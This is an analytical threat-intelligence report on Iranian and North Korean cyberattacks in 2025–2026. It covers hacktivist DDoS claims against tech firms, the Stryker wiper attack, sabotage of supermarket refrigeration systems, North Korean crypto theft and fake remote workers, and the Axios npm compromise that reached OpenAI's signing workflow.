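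Iran's hackers may have been able to attack Albania and Israel because they knew networks there well, but may not have prepared enough access to American companies. They had attacked Albania's government in 2022 and Israeli organisations for years. Israeli strikes may also have made it harder to prepare new attacks. SC Media reported that Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, said it was unclear whether the strikes had affected Iran's cyber capabilities. But some disruptive attacks need little preparation. IRGC hackers could have looked for more industrial devices with default passwords, as they had during the war in Gaza.

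Fear of escalation is a better explanation for why they apparently didn't. Before the American strikes, the Trump administration had told allies that it would stay out of the war unless Iran directly targeted Americans, according to Axios' *U.S. companies brace for Israel-Iran cyber spillover* (2025). An attack on an American company could have given the administration a reason to join. After the strikes, such an attack could have led to more bombing. Iran gave advance warning before firing missiles at the base in Qatar and accepted a ceasefire the next day, so it probably wanted to end the fighting.

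No public order or intercepted conversation confirms that Iran held its hackers back for this reason. Fear of escalation and a lack of prepared access could also have played a part. The war that began in February 2026 supports the escalation explanation, because Iran had told allied groups to attack if an enemy crossed a red line such as killing the supreme leader, according to an analyst quoted in Route Fifty's *Iran-linked hacktivists could target governments, experts warn* (2026). The war also weakens the shutdown explanation, because Iranian hackers attacked even though strikes had made the country's internet highly unstable (StateScoop, 2026).

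## The war with Iran in 2026: cyberattacks on technology companies

The war that the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026 has given Iran's hackers far more time than the twelve days of fighting in June 2025 did. The 60-day memorandum between the United States and Iran from June 2026 expired on 17 August without a permanent deal, according to Scripps News' *US-Iran 60-day ceasefire agreement expires with no permanent deal in sight* (2026). According to ABC News, talks were stalled and strikes were continuing in early December. The United States said it was blockading Iranian ports, while Iran claimed control of the Strait of Hormuz and kept claiming attacks on ships there.

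Pro-Iranian hacktivists have taken credit for outages at several well-known technology companies during the war, but nobody has confirmed that the hacktivists caused any of them. The most damaging known attacks hit an American medical technology company in March and French supermarkets in October. American and French authorities have linked these two attacks to the Iranian state.

### The first three days

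Radware's *Retaliatory Hacktivist DDoS Activity Following Operation Epic Fury/Roaring Lion* (2026) counted 149 DDoS attacks that 12 hacktivist groups claimed on Telegram between 28 February and 2 March, against 110 organisations in 16 countries. Radware compared each claim with a report from a public website-testing service to check the target and the time, and to avoid counting a claim twice. It did not try to measure the damage, so some of the attacks may have had no effect.

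The first strikes hit Iran at 6:30 UTC on 28 February, and the first claim of a cyberattack came almost nine hours later, when Hider Nex, a Tunisian group, said it had attacked Bezeq, a large Israeli telecoms company. That evening Keymous+, a group probably based in Algeria, claimed attacks on Bezeq and several other Israeli telecoms and technology companies. Keymous+ and another group, DieNet, made just over half of the 149 claims. Keymous+ also commits cybercrime for money, so it may value the publicity as much as the cause.

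The pro-Russian group NoName057(16) made 22% of the claims, or about 33. Only about seven of these were in the Middle East, where the group began attacking Israeli targets on 2 March. About 25 were in Europe, where Radware considered the activity fairly routine. All groups together made 19 claims against Denmark, which was about to hold a general election. Most of the pro-Russian activity therefore probably had little to do with Iran.

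Some of the other attacks would also have happened without the war. Radware counted 1,308 claimed attacks worldwide in March, 103.1% more than in February, according to CTech's *One in six geopolitical cyberattacks worldwide targeted Israel*. February therefore had about 644, or 23 a day. At that rate, three days would have produced about 69 claims, so the war may account for about 80 of the 149. The increase lasted beyond the first weekend, since March averaged 42 claims a day, but a monthly total can't show whether the groups were losing interest by the end of the month.

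Technology companies were a small part of the targets. Government bodies made up 47.8% of the organisations in Radware's three-day count, financial companies 11.9% and telecoms companies 6.7%. Only eight of the claimed attacks were on countries outside the Middle East and Europe, so very few can have been on American companies. Sophos, another security company, wrote early in the war that nobody had yet observed sophisticated retaliation by Iranian state hackers.

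### Outages at well-known technology companies

In April and May, pro-Iranian groups began to claim attacks on companies with millions of users. The first two reported victims were the financial company Chime and the social network Pinterest, according to Bloomberg's *Pro-Iran group takes credit for cyberattacks on Chime, Pinterest*. The 313 Team, which had claimed the Truth Social outage in June 2025, then took credit for disrupting the social network Bluesky, according to SecurityWeek's *Bluesky Disrupted by Sophisticated DDoS Attack*. TechRadar's *Pro-Iran hackers claim recent Spotify outage was revenge for US action* also links the group to an attack on Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu operating system.

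| Company | Date in 2026 | Claimant | Stated reason | What the company confirmed | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chime | 1 April | A pro-Iranian group | — | A website disruption, without giving the cause | "Brief" |
| Pinterest | 7 April | The same group | — | A DDoS attack that affected less than 2% of its traffic | Minutes |
| Bluesky | 15–16 April | 313 Team | — | A DDoS attack | About 24 hours, with intermittent outages |
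| Canonical | Shortly before 12 May | 313 Team | — | A sustained attack on its web systems | — |
| Spotify | 12 May | 313 Team | Revenge for the killing of Khamenei | Problems with its app, without giving the cause | About 5 hours |
| Everbridge | June | 313 Team | — | No attack | — |
| Microsoft 365 | November | — | — | A software bug | Nearly 24 hours |

Pinterest, Bluesky and Canonical confirmed that they had been attacked. The evidence of a DDoS attack on Chime comes from an anonymous person who spoke to Bloomberg. Spotify said only that its app had problems. None of these companies' statements named an attacker, so only the 313 Team's own claims link it to the outages.

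Confirming that an attack happened does little to support a group's claim of responsibility, because anyone can see that a popular service has failed and take credit. The 313 Team said its attack on Bluesky would last three hours, but it lasted about 24. The group may have continued because the attack was working, or it may not have controlled the attack at all. A claim would be more convincing if the group named a company and a starting time in advance and the attack began on schedule. Technical evidence that the traffic came from the group's machines would be better still.

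A group that wants credit for an attack has many by other people to choose from. CTech reported that Radware's customers in the technology sector each faced an average of 509 network-level DDoS attacks a day in the first half of 2026. Most of these must have failed, but the group only has to wait for one that succeeds and claim it.

Large services also fail without any attack. Microsoft attributed the November outage to a dormant networking bug, a rise in Teams traffic and safeguards that failed to contain the problem, according to International Business Times' *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). When SecurityWeek's *Microsoft 365 Outage Disrupts Outlook, Exchange Online and Teams* (2026) appeared, Microsoft hadn't yet found the cause but had disclosed no evidence of a cyberattack. In the first few days, a hacktivist group could have claimed the outage before Microsoft was able to explain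 it.

The attackers seem to have chosen companies more for publicity than to punish them. Truth Social had an obvious connection with Trump, but Spotify is Swedish and Canonical is British. The 313 Team described the Spotify attack as revenge for Khamenei's death, but the attack came ten weeks later and Spotify had no evident part in the death. Groups also claimed attacks on ChatGPT, which, like Spotify, had a large audience.

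Most of the outages were a nuisance, but the one at Canonical was potentially more serious because Ubuntu runs on many companies' servers. Users wrote on forums that they couldn't install Ubuntu or download updates, and that a service providing security information was affected. A long outage could delay security fixes at organisations the attackers weren't targeting.

### The attack on Stryker

On 11 March hackers wiped thousands of devices belonging to Stryker, a Michigan company that makes implants and hospital equipment. Bloomberg's *Cyberattack Hits Stryker; Pro-Iran Group Claims Credit* (2026) reported that day that many of its employees around the world could not work and went home. The pro-Iran group Handala claimed responsibility, but neither Stryker nor any government agency had yet confirmed that an Iranian group was involved.

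The hackers misused Microsoft Intune, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Companies use Intune to manage their employees' computers and phones from one place. Administrators can use it to install software, change settings or erase a lost laptop. But someone who takes over a sufficiently powerful administrator account can also use it to erase thousands of devices, which is otherwise the hardest part of a wiper attack.

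Stryker's description of the attack changed during the investigation, which suggests that a victim's early statements can be wrong even when it has no reason to mislead anyone. On 12 March the company said it had found no malware and that the incident was limited to its internal Microsoft systems. By 23 March investigators had found a malicious file that the hackers had used to run commands and hide their activity, according to Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026). The file could not spread by itself. In a filing that month Stryker also said the disruption had gone beyond its Microsoft systems.

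The attack disrupted Stryker's ordering, manufacturing and shipping. Hospitals had to reschedule some operations because implants made for particular patients arrived late. Stryker later said that the attack had a material effect on its first-quarter earnings but that it did not expect one for the full year.

Stryker's medical products kept working. Some ran on hospitals' own computers and others on Amazon's or Google's cloud, separate from the systems the hackers had reached. The company acknowledged that some hospitals might have stopped sending data through LIFENET, its system for transmitting patient information, even though LIFENET was working normally.

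The attack shows the risk of relying on one supplier's management tool, but it is not evidence that Microsoft was the target. The hackers used Stryker's own Intune set-up, so they did not need to break into Microsoft. Changing supplier would not remove the risk, because any tool that can erase lost laptops gives its administrators much the same power. A company can reduce the risk by requiring a second person to approve commands that affect many devices.

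It is unclear why Handala chose Stryker. The group said it was retaliating for cyberattacks on Iran and its allies, which explains why it might attack an American company but not why it picked one that makes hospital equipment. By contrast, the owner's remarks about bombing Iran explain why hackers chose Las Vegas Sands. Handala may have wanted to retaliate by destroying data, and picked Stryker because it already had access to the company's network, or could get it easily, and expected an attack on such a large company to make the news.

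The evidence for who carried out this attack is much stronger than for the DDoS attacks. On 19 March the U.S. Justice Department said that Iran's intelligence ministry had used one of Handala's websites to claim the attack. This identifies only who claimed the attack, but the FBI also found that destructive attacks were among the usual methods of the people behind the sites, and Cybersecurity Dive reported that the authorities had confirmed Handala's responsibility. According to SecurityWeek, security researchers widely regard Handala as a cover for Void Manticore, an Iranian state hacking group.

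### Water systems, refrigerators and ships

On 7 April, the day of the Pinterest attack, CISA warned that hackers aligned with Iran had disrupted industrial equipment in the American water and energy sectors and caused financial losses. So attacks on industry were under way while the hacktivists were claiming outages at technology companies.

Antipov (2026) reported in *Хакеры кричат «мы всё уничтожили», компании отвечают «да так, у Microsoft глюк»* that by July analysts had linked a series of attacks on American industrial systems to Iranian cyber units. According to Sabin (2026) in *Iran's hackers are gearing up for AI-powered disruption*, suspected Iranian hackers that summer targeted water treatment systems, as well as refrigeration equipment in shops on American military bases.

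The refrigeration attacks then reached Europe. On 11 and 12 October hackers changed the defrost settings at more than 700 shops in France. This caused fires, damaged equipment and spoiled food worth an estimated tens of millions of euros, according to IntelFusions' *Iranian OT hackers add AI to their attack workflow* (2026). On 9 November France attributed the attack to Shahid Kaveh, a unit of the IRGC's cyber command. A wider wave of attacks on European industrial systems followed that month. Sabin, citing The Wall Street Journal, writes that American officials are also investigating whether Iran was behind cyberattacks on as many as 50 commercial ships, but have not publicly attributed them.

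Some of this activity began before the war. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, studied CyberAv3ngers' operations from February 2025 to August 2026. Many researchers treat CyberAv3ngers as the same group as Shahid Kaveh, or as part of it. Over those 18 months, CyberAv3ngers went from targeting one manufacturer's industrial controllers to targeting those of several, and attacked water and energy organisations in the United States and Britain, according to The Hacker News' *Iran-Linked Hackers Escalate Campaign Targeting U.S. and U.K. Water and Energy Systems* (2026). The hackers mostly connected to controllers exposed to the internet and sent them ordinary industrial commands, which are hard to distinguish from legitimate use.

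The campaign Unit 42 describes started a year before the war and four months before the strikes of June 2025, so neither can have caused it. The war may still have changed what the hackers did with their access. Sean Tufts of the security company Claroty told Sabin that Iranian hackers had "taken the gloves off". In late 2023 they mostly replaced the display on a controller's screen with a political message. *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities* (Geller, 2026) reports that they have since begun to sabotage computers used for safety.

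### Whether technology companies were the preferred target

Different groups carried out the attacks on technology companies and the later attacks on water and food. The 313 Team claimed most of the outages, the intelligence ministry controlled Handala's websites, and France blamed an IRGC unit for the supermarket attack. There is no sign that any of them switched from technology companies to water or food.

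Hacktivists mostly claimed attacks on government websites at the start of the war, so technology companies were not the main target then either. Early news coverage probably exaggerated the share of attacks that hit technology companies, because those attacks were more visible. When Spotify fails, thousands of people complain within half an hour and journalists write about it, while a small water utility may have to reset a controller without anyone outside noticing.

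The later coverage could instead undercount attacks. Markus Mueller of Nozomi Networks told Sabin that groups aligned with Iran had become less vocal about their operations in recent months. If so, fewer claims about technology companies would not necessarily mean fewer attacks on them. Spying is even easier to miss, as it was at Hewlett Packard Enterprise, so Iranian spies could have broken into technology companies in 2026 and not yet been found.

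On the present evidence, technology companies were an early and visible target for groups that wanted attention. The hackers who did the most damage made more use of technology companies' products, such as Intune in the attack on Stryker. In France they attacked refrigeration controllers, and the French authorities named models from Danfoss, Copeland and Dixell. An attacker can reach hundreds of shops through a product they have all connected to the internet, without breaking into the manufacturer. Iran's physical strikes on data centres, by contrast, targeted the technology companies' own buildings.

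### Recorded Future's findings on AI

Iranian hackers also use the products of AI companies. In October 2024 OpenAI banned accounts that it linked to CyberAv3ngers, whose members had used ChatGPT to research default passwords for industrial controllers and to write scripts. In 2026 Recorded Future, which calls the group GreenJuliett, found signs that the group had moved beyond individual chatbot accounts (IntelFusions, 20 November; Sabin, 2 December).

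In October, Recorded Future found a LiteLLM configuration on servers that it thinks the group's operators probably use. LiteLLM is free software that gives users access to several AI models through one interface, so hackers could switch to another model if an AI company closed their account. The researchers also found chat applications set up for Persian speakers.

Servers that the group uses to hide its location had also communicated with infrastructure that hosts Anthropic's Claude. Recorded Future stressed that it had not confirmed any misuse. The connections alone do not show what anyone asked the model to do, or whether they used it for hacking. IntelFusions mentions no attempt by the group to break into Anthropic or OpenAI.

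Recorded Future believes the group or an affiliate was probably behind the two recent waves of attacks on European industrial systems. But it has not independently linked the group's servers to the refrigeration attacks and does not know whether those attacks involved AI. In late November it found servers that were "primed for use", but it saw no new targeting and could not tell whether another attack was coming.

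The evidence on the group's search for targets is firmer. Between August and October, servers linked to the group scanned or tried to break into Fortinet firewalls in Bahrain, Israel, Jordan, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. These firewalls often protect industrial networks. The group also seems to be preparing to target security cameras and other connected devices.

The same research covers ARTEX, a free AI agent that can carry out break-ins largely on its own. Recorded Future counted 1,506 servers running it on 21 October and 2,978 on 19 November, in 58 countries. The increase does not measure Iranian activity, because the servers could belong to anyone, including people testing their own systems, and only about one in six stayed online for the whole period.

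AI could have helped with the refrigeration attacks. Claroty had spent six months researching Danfoss refrigeration equipment by hand, and Tufts said the company later reproduced the work with AI in 28 minutes for about $6. An Israeli specialist who responds to such attacks told NPR that AI appeared to be helping Iranian hackers understand the equipment. But Claroty's test shows only that the help was available and cheap. Sabin reports that geopolitical events are driving more of the increase in industrial hacking than AI is.

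### The American response

The United States first tried to take away the hackers' publicity. On 19 March the Justice Department announced it had seized four websites that Iran's intelligence ministry used, including two of Handala's. Handala's site was back by the next day, according to CP24's *Iran linked hackers restore website after US seizes domains* (2026). Ari Ben Am of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, said earlier removals of the group's websites and social media accounts had never slowed it much. The State Department also offered up to $10 million for information about people who attack American infrastructure for a foreign government.

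On 24 August, the US Treasury imposed sanctions on nearly 60 people, companies and ships, including five hackers who worked for Iran's intelligence ministry. It accused three of the hackers of carrying out most of their group's break-ins at American companies since late 2023. Prosecutors had charged four of the five the week before the sanctions. The Hacker News' *U.S. Sanctions Iran-Linked Hackers Behind Critical Infrastructure Breaches* (2026) connects the hackers to the Mabna Institute, a company accused of stealing from hundreds of universities.

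Most of the conduct that the Treasury described took place between 2023 and 2025, before the war. The Treasury did not mention Handala, the 313 Team or CyberAv3ngers in its account of these hackers, so the sanctions did not directly punish the best-known attacks of 2026. Another measure announced the same day might have a broader effect, because it lets the United States sanction anyone, anywhere, who works in Iran's technology or digital-asset sectors. This could make it harder for hackers to buy equipment or move cryptocurrency, but it could also give Iran another reason to steal technology.

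Attacks did not visibly fall after the sanctions. The attack on the French supermarkets came seven weeks later, and the wider wave in Europe came in November. Recorded Future saw CyberAv3ngers continue to target industrial controllers until at least 30 October. But the numbers before and after the sanctions are hard to compare, because Radware's count covers only the first half of the year and Unit 42's data end in August.

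The autumn attacks also don't show that the sanctions provoked Iran. The memorandum with the United States had expired a week before the Treasury imposed them, so Iran had two new reasons to escalate at almost the same time. It was also still under attack and facing a naval blockade, each a greater provocation than sanctions on five hackers. The unit that France blamed belongs to the IRGC, whereas the five hackers worked for the intelligence ministry.

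## North Korea: constant sanctions, theft for money and a compromise that reached OpenAI

Iran faced several new provocations in 2026, but North Korea's situation has changed much less because the UN Security Council has not tightened its sanctions on the country since 2017. In 2014 North Korean hackers destroyed a Western company's data to punish it, but they now mostly use technology companies to earn wages or to reach people who hold cryptocurrency. In March 2026 one of their attacks reached OpenAI.

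### Whether sanctions or cryptocurrency came first

Until 2016, UN resolutions mainly restricted weapons, related goods and finance. The 2016 and 2017 resolutions restricted and then banned important exports such as coal, seafood and textiles, which reduced North Korea's legal income much more. If sanctions pushed the country into theft, the shift to theft should have come after these later resolutions.

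| Year | New UN sanctions | Attacks attributed to North Korea |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | January and March | Wipers hit South Korean banks and broadcasters on 20 March |
| 2014 | None | Hackers destroy data at Sony Pictures in November |
| 2016 | March and November | Hackers steal $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in February |
| 2017 | June, August, September and December | WannaCry, a program that encrypts files and demands payment, spreads worldwide in May |
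| 2018–2026 | None | Hackers repeatedly steal large amounts of cryptocurrency |

Only the 2013 attack came soon after new sanctions. It took place 13 days after the March resolution, but also during a joint American and South Korean military exercise, which North Korea regards as a provocation. The theft from Bangladesh came about a month before the first sanctions of 2016, and WannaCry about three weeks before the first sanctions of 2017. So North Korea's hackers were already trying to make money before the Security Council banned the country's main exports, though earlier sanctions may have given them a reason to.

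The move to cryptocurrency theft is harder to date. Between 2016 and 2017, after other units had robbed banks, North Korea's Reconnaissance General Bureau set up a special team to steal cryptocurrency, according to the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *The DPRK’s Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025). The monitoring team, which 11 governments formed after a UN expert panel disbanded, gives two reasons for the change: sanctions were tightening as the economy got worse, and the cryptocurrency industry was growing fast with weak security. In 2017 the Security Council passed four sanctions resolutions and the price of a bitcoin rose from about $1,000 to nearly $20,000, so the timing can't show which reason mattered more.

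Iran has also been under heavy sanctions and has capable hackers, but it has no known record of cryptocurrency theft on North Korea's scale. This suggests that sanctions alone are not enough to produce such theft. Criminals in countries without sanctions also steal cryptocurrency, because it is valuable and easy to move.

North Korea's hackers stole at least $1.19 billion in cryptocurrency in 2024, about 50% more than in 2023. The country also earned so much from selling weapons to Russia that year that theft's share of its foreign currency fell to about a third. The monitoring team thinks the country probably earned more in 2024 than it had before the wider sanctions of 2016 and 2017. If it stole only to replace lost exports, the thefts should have slowed down. But a government with an expensive nuclear programme may always want more money, so this doesn't rule out sanctions as a motive.

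The yearly totals are also a poor measure of how much pressure North Korea is under, because one careless employee can make possible a theft large enough to change a whole year's figure. The US State Department put the 2025 total at more than $2 billion, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026). A single theft at the exchange Bybit accounted for $1.46 billion of this, according to TRM Labs' *North Korea Stole 76% of All Crypto Hack Value in 2026* (2026). Without Bybit, the total would have been less than half that of 2024. The Block's *North Korea accounts for 76% of 2026 crypto hack losses* (2026) reported that the hackers took about $577 million in the first four months of 2026, all of it in two thefts in April.

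Sanctions have given North Korea a lasting reason to steal. But the growth of the cryptocurrency industry, which is rich and badly protected, better explains why the country steals cryptocurrency and why the amounts became so large.

### Sony Pictures and why so few attacks like it followed

The clearest case of North Korean retaliation against a Western company is the attack on Sony Pictures, the Japanese electronics group's American film studio. In June 2014 North Korea's foreign ministry threatened retaliation over *The Interview*, a comedy about a plot to kill Kim Jong-un. On 24 November hackers calling themselves the Guardians of Peace wiped thousands of the studio's computers. They published employees' emails and several unreleased films, and later threatened cinemas that planned to show the comedy. The FBI blamed North Korea on 19 December.

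The choice of victims supports this explanation. US prosecutors said in 2018 that the same hackers had also sent malicious emails to a cinema chain and a British company that was making a series about a nuclear scientist held captive in North Korea. The wiper attack came about five months after the ministry's threat, similar to the delay before the attack on Las Vegas Sands.

No comparable attack on a Western company has followed. Perhaps North Korea has had less to punish since then, although Western politicians and journalists have continued to mock Kim. Sony first cancelled the film's release, then showed it online and in a few hundred cinemas. Another film company dropped a thriller set in North Korea that December.

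Fear of an American response explains less about North Korea's behavior than about Iran's. The monitoring team describes North Korea as very willing to take risks. Its hackers have used ransomware to extort American hospitals, so they are evidently prepared to harm Americans for money.

The most likely reason is that destroying a company's data earns nothing. The monitoring team attributes the Sony attack, the theft from Bangladesh and WannaCry to the same group, Temp.Hermit, so people who could carry out another Sony attack had more profitable work. A wiper also destroys access that the hackers could have used for theft, and a public threat warns other possible victims.

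### Technology companies as a way to the money

Cryptocurrency exchanges rely on other companies' software, and North Korean hackers often attack those companies first. Bybit, a Dubai-based exchange, used Safe{Wallet}, which required several Bybit employees to approve a transfer from the exchange's main store of cryptocurrency. In early February 2025 hackers got into a Safe{Wallet} developer's computer, probably by posing as recruiters and sending a coding test that contained malware. This gave them a way into Safe{Wallet}'s Amazon cloud account.

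On 21 February the hackers changed the code of the web page where Bybit's staff approved transfers. The page showed the staff a routine internal transfer, but their approval gave the hackers control of the wallet. The monitoring team found that hackers had robbed the Japanese exchange DMM Bitcoin in a similar way in 2024, through an employee of its wallet supplier, Ginco.

Some of the companies North Korean hackers attack have no special connection with cryptocurrency. In 2023 they broke into 3CX, which makes software for phone and video calls, and altered its Windows and Mac programs so that customers installed a backdoor. Like the hackers who attacked Viasat, they were after the company's customers, but they were looking for customers with money.

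### Remote workers under false names

Technology companies also pay North Koreans directly, usually without knowing it. Two UN resolutions from 2017 barred countries from giving North Koreans work permits without special approval and gave those countries until December 2019 to send home North Koreans already earning money there. The monitoring team thinks this deadline, the pandemic and better facilities for working from North Korea all helped reduce the number of countries where IT teams operate. Sanctions probably also affected how these people work, because someone who can't legally take a job has to hide their nationality.

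The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*, from April 2026, describes one such scheme. Between about 2021 and October 2024, a group used the stolen identities of more than 80 Americans to get remote jobs at over 100 American companies. The companies sent laptops to what they thought were their new employees' homes. Accomplices in the United States kept hundreds of these laptops in their houses and attached devices that let the real workers control them from abroad. Shell companies collected the pay.

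The scheme earned North Korea more than $5 million, or very roughly $50,000 per employer. It cost the companies at least another $3 million in legal fees, network repairs and other damage. One of the two organisers was sentenced to nine years in prison and the other to seven years and eight months.

There are many such schemes. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme* describes a man who sold stolen identities to workers who then got jobs at 40 American companies. In another announcement, the department counted eight people sentenced in five months for hosting laptops in the United States. These numbers reflect how hard prosecutors are working, but they can't show whether the number of workers is rising.

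Estimates of the total income also differ widely. The Justice Department puts it at hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and the monitoring team estimates $350 million to $800 million for 2024. The FBI's estimate, as reported by Fortune, is hundreds of millions to $1 billion over five years, or at most $200 million a year on average. As a rough check, the monitoring team's own count totals about 1,600 to 3,100 workers in North Korea and abroad, who earn an average of about $10,000 a month. That would produce about $200 million to $370 million a year, so the higher estimates require more workers or higher pay than the team could confirm.

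The workers seem to choose employers mainly for the wages. *North Korean Job Fraud Expands Beyond IT Into Healthcare and Sales* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported in August that they had moved into jobs that have little to do with technology. They also apply in large numbers. A security executive told Axios that suspected North Koreans made up more than 90% of the people who applied within 12 hours for a job at a large company (*How North Korea's IT army is hacking the global job market*, 2025). South Korean police disclosed their first case of such a worker only in October 2026, although South Korea may be where a North Korean can most easily pass as a local (Park, 2026, *Suspected N. Korean IT worker found at S. Korean firm*).

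AI companies also receive these applications. Google, a frontier AI developer, told reporters in 2025 that North Koreans had applied for its jobs, though it did not report hiring any. The best documented theft by such a worker at a company that develops AI was at a Californian defence contractor that makes AI-powered equipment. Between January and April 2024, someone abroad used one of the contractor's laptops to take technical files, including some that American law forbids exporting without permission.

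The contractor was one of more than 100 employers in the scheme, so the workers may have noticed the files only after they were hired. Organizations in North Korea would still have wanted the files. The monitoring team found that an IT company under the country's munitions department, whose staff also worked remotely for foreign companies, had diagrams of missile guidance circuits and had tried to buy drone parts.

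A fake job-application website that the security company Validin discovered is better evidence of deliberate interest in AI companies. North Korean operatives aimed it at people applying to major American AI and cryptocurrency companies, according to Lyngaas's *North Korean operatives running fake job portal targeting US AI firms*. They wanted to get into the applicants' computers before the applicants started work, and were looking for both money and know-how.

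### The Axios compromise of 31 March 2026

Axios, which is unrelated to the news site, is free software that JavaScript programs use to exchange data over the web. Developers download it from npm, a public registry of software packages. *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package* (Larsen, Lenz and colleagues, 2026), Google's analysis of the attack, reports more than 100 million downloads a week for one line of versions and 83 million for an older one. Microsoft (2026) gives a lower total of over 70 million. By either count, an attacker who controls Axios can reach a great many companies.

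The attack began about two weeks earlier, when the hackers approached the software's lead maintainer, whose account Solar Designer (2026) copied to a security mailing list. They posed as the founder of a real company and invited the maintainer to a Slack workspace with the company's branding. The workspace had channels full of LinkedIn posts, as well as probably fake profiles of the company's staff and of other software maintainers. The hackers then arranged a Microsoft Teams meeting that several people seemed to attend. During the meeting, the maintainer saw a message that something on their computer was out of date and installed what looked like an update, which gave the hackers remote control of the computer.

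| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 March, 05:57 | The hackers publish a harmless package called plain-crypto-js |
| 31 March, 00:21 | They publish Axios 1.14.1, which also installs a new, malicious version of plain-crypto-js |
| About 01:00 | They publish Axios 0.30.4 with the same addition. Users notice and report the problem, and the hackers delete the reports |
| 01:38 | Another member of the Axios project proposes a warning about the two versions, then tells users about the deleted reports and contacts npm |
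| 03:15 | npm removes both versions of Axios |
| 03:29 | npm removes plain-crypto-js |

Version 1.14.1 was therefore available for just under three hours and 0.30.4 for a little over two. The maintainer's npm account had two-factor login, according to Datadog Security Labs, but that offers little protection once an attacker controls the owner's computer.

The hackers added plain-crypto-js to the list of packages that Axios needs but left Axios's own code unchanged, so programs that used it kept working normally. When npm installed plain-crypto-js, it automatically ran a script that identified the operating system and downloaded a backdoor for Windows, macOS or Linux. The script then deleted itself and replaced the file that had started it with a clean one. The hackers had published a harmless version of the package a day earlier, which gave it a short history and made it look less suspicious.

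The backdoor contacted the hackers' server every 60 seconds. It could send them a description of the computer, list its files and run any other program they chose. Many developers' systems automatically accept the newest version of a package, so these systems could install the backdoor without anyone deciding to update Axios.

By Google's figures, people and automated systems download that line of versions 100 million times a week, or roughly 1.7 million times in just under three hours. Many of those downloads would have been of older, safe versions, so far fewer computers must have been infected.

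Google attributed the attack to UNC1069, a North Korean group it describes as financially motivated. The backdoor was a new version of one the group had used before, and it identified itself to a server in the same unusual way. Someone had also connected to the attack server through a VPN address that the group had used earlier. Microsoft separately attributed the attack to Sapphire Sleet, its name for a North Korean state group that overlaps with UNC1069 and mainly wants to steal cryptocurrency. The monitoring team calls the same hackers CryptoCore. In 2024 the hackers contacted more than 1,200 employees of cryptocurrency companies, invited possible victims to Slack and sent them tests that contained malware. The maintainer of Axios described a similar approach.

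### What OpenAI found and replaced

One of the systems that installed Axios 1.14.1 belonged to OpenAI. The company prepares its Mac applications for release with GitHub Actions, a service that automatically runs a fixed series of tasks, called a workflow. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), published on 10 April, says that one of these workflows downloaded and ran the malicious version on 31 March.

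The workflow had access to the certificate OpenAI uses to sign ChatGPT Desktop, its web browser Atlas and two versions of its coding tool Codex. A Mac checks this signature to confirm that an application comes from OpenAI. The workflow also had access to the material needed for notarization, Apple's process for scanning and approving applications. With both, a hacker could have released malware that a Mac would accept as a genuine OpenAI product.

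OpenAI concluded that the malware probably did not steal the certificate, based on when the malware ran and when the workflow loaded the certificate. It found no evidence that anyone had reached user data, altered its software or compromised its systems or intellectual property. These are the company's own findings, and it has an interest in reassuring customers, but it hired an outside firm to help investigate. It also acted as if the hackers had the certificate.

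OpenAI replaced the certificate, published new versions of the applications and checked that all past notarizations were expected. Apple stopped approving new software signed with the old certificate. OpenAI planned to wait until 8 May to cancel the old certificate completely, because cancelling it immediately could have stopped customers from installing genuine applications or opening them for the first time.

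OpenAI blamed its own settings. The workflow referred to a tool by a label whose contents could change, instead of a code that identifies one exact version. It also had no minimum age for new packages. npm removed the malicious version within three hours, so a one-day waiting period would have kept it out.

### Whether the hackers chose OpenAI

The hackers clearly chose Axios, because they spent two weeks deceiving its maintainer. There is much less reason to think they chose OpenAI. They could not control who installed the package during those three hours, and OpenAI installed it only because of a mistake in its settings. Google and Microsoft both say the malicious script checked a computer's operating system, but neither describes a check for a particular company.

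The group's earlier behaviour also suggests that OpenAI was merely exposed. Sapphire Sleet usually attacks cryptocurrency, finance and venture capital companies. The monitoring team says it approaches many victims, with somewhat less skill than the hackers who robbed Bybit. Google's chief threat analyst told The Hacker News (2026) that North Korean hackers have historically used supply-chain attacks to steal cryptocurrency. Such a group would want to infect as many developers as possible and then look for those with something to steal.

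Even thieves with no interest in AI could have used OpenAI's certificate to disguise malware as ChatGPT and steal from customers who owned cryptocurrency. But an attacker planning this would presumably have built malware that waited for the workflow to load the certificate. OpenAI found that the malware's timing was wrong, which fits a general-purpose program better.

The timing gives no reason to suspect retaliation either. The war with Iran was a month old, but it had no apparent connection with a North Korean group that steals cryptocurrency, and the UN had imposed no new sanctions on North Korea.

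The hackers could still have become interested in OpenAI after the infection. The backdoor reported each computer's name and running programs, which might have shown them whose computer they had infected. Records from their server would show whether they sent OpenAI's machine any special commands. OpenAI reported no sign that they had gone further into its systems.

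## Attacks on ChatGPT claimed in the name of a war, 2023 and 2026

Unlike the North Korean hackers who probably reached OpenAI by accident in 2026, a group calling itself Anonymous Sudan attacked the company on purpose in November 2023. It disrupted ChatGPT with a DDoS attack and cited OpenAI's supposed support for Israel, which was then at war in Gaza. This is the earliest well-documented attack on a frontier AI developer over a war. In October 2024 American prosecutors charged two Sudanese brothers with running the group, which many analysts had thought was a Russian front.

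### The outages of November and December 2023

OpenAI had introduced new features that week, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, at first blamed the outages on high demand, according to *Cyberattack Strikes OpenAI*. The Decoder's *DDoS attack hits ChatGPT and OpenAI's API* (2023) reported that use of the features far exceeded the company's expectations and that Altman warned of further instability. The company gave a different explanation on the evening of 8 November.

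| Pacific time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 November | OpenAI reports partial outages |
| 8 November, 05:54 | OpenAI investigates a major outage, which lasts about 90 minutes |
| 12:03 | It investigates a new problem |
| 12:41 | It reports a fix |
| 17:23 | ChatGPT and the API, which connects other companies' software to OpenAI's models, are still failing periodically |
| 19:49 | OpenAI says the traffic looks like a DDoS attack |
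| 9 November, 13:21 | OpenAI reports that its services are back to normal |

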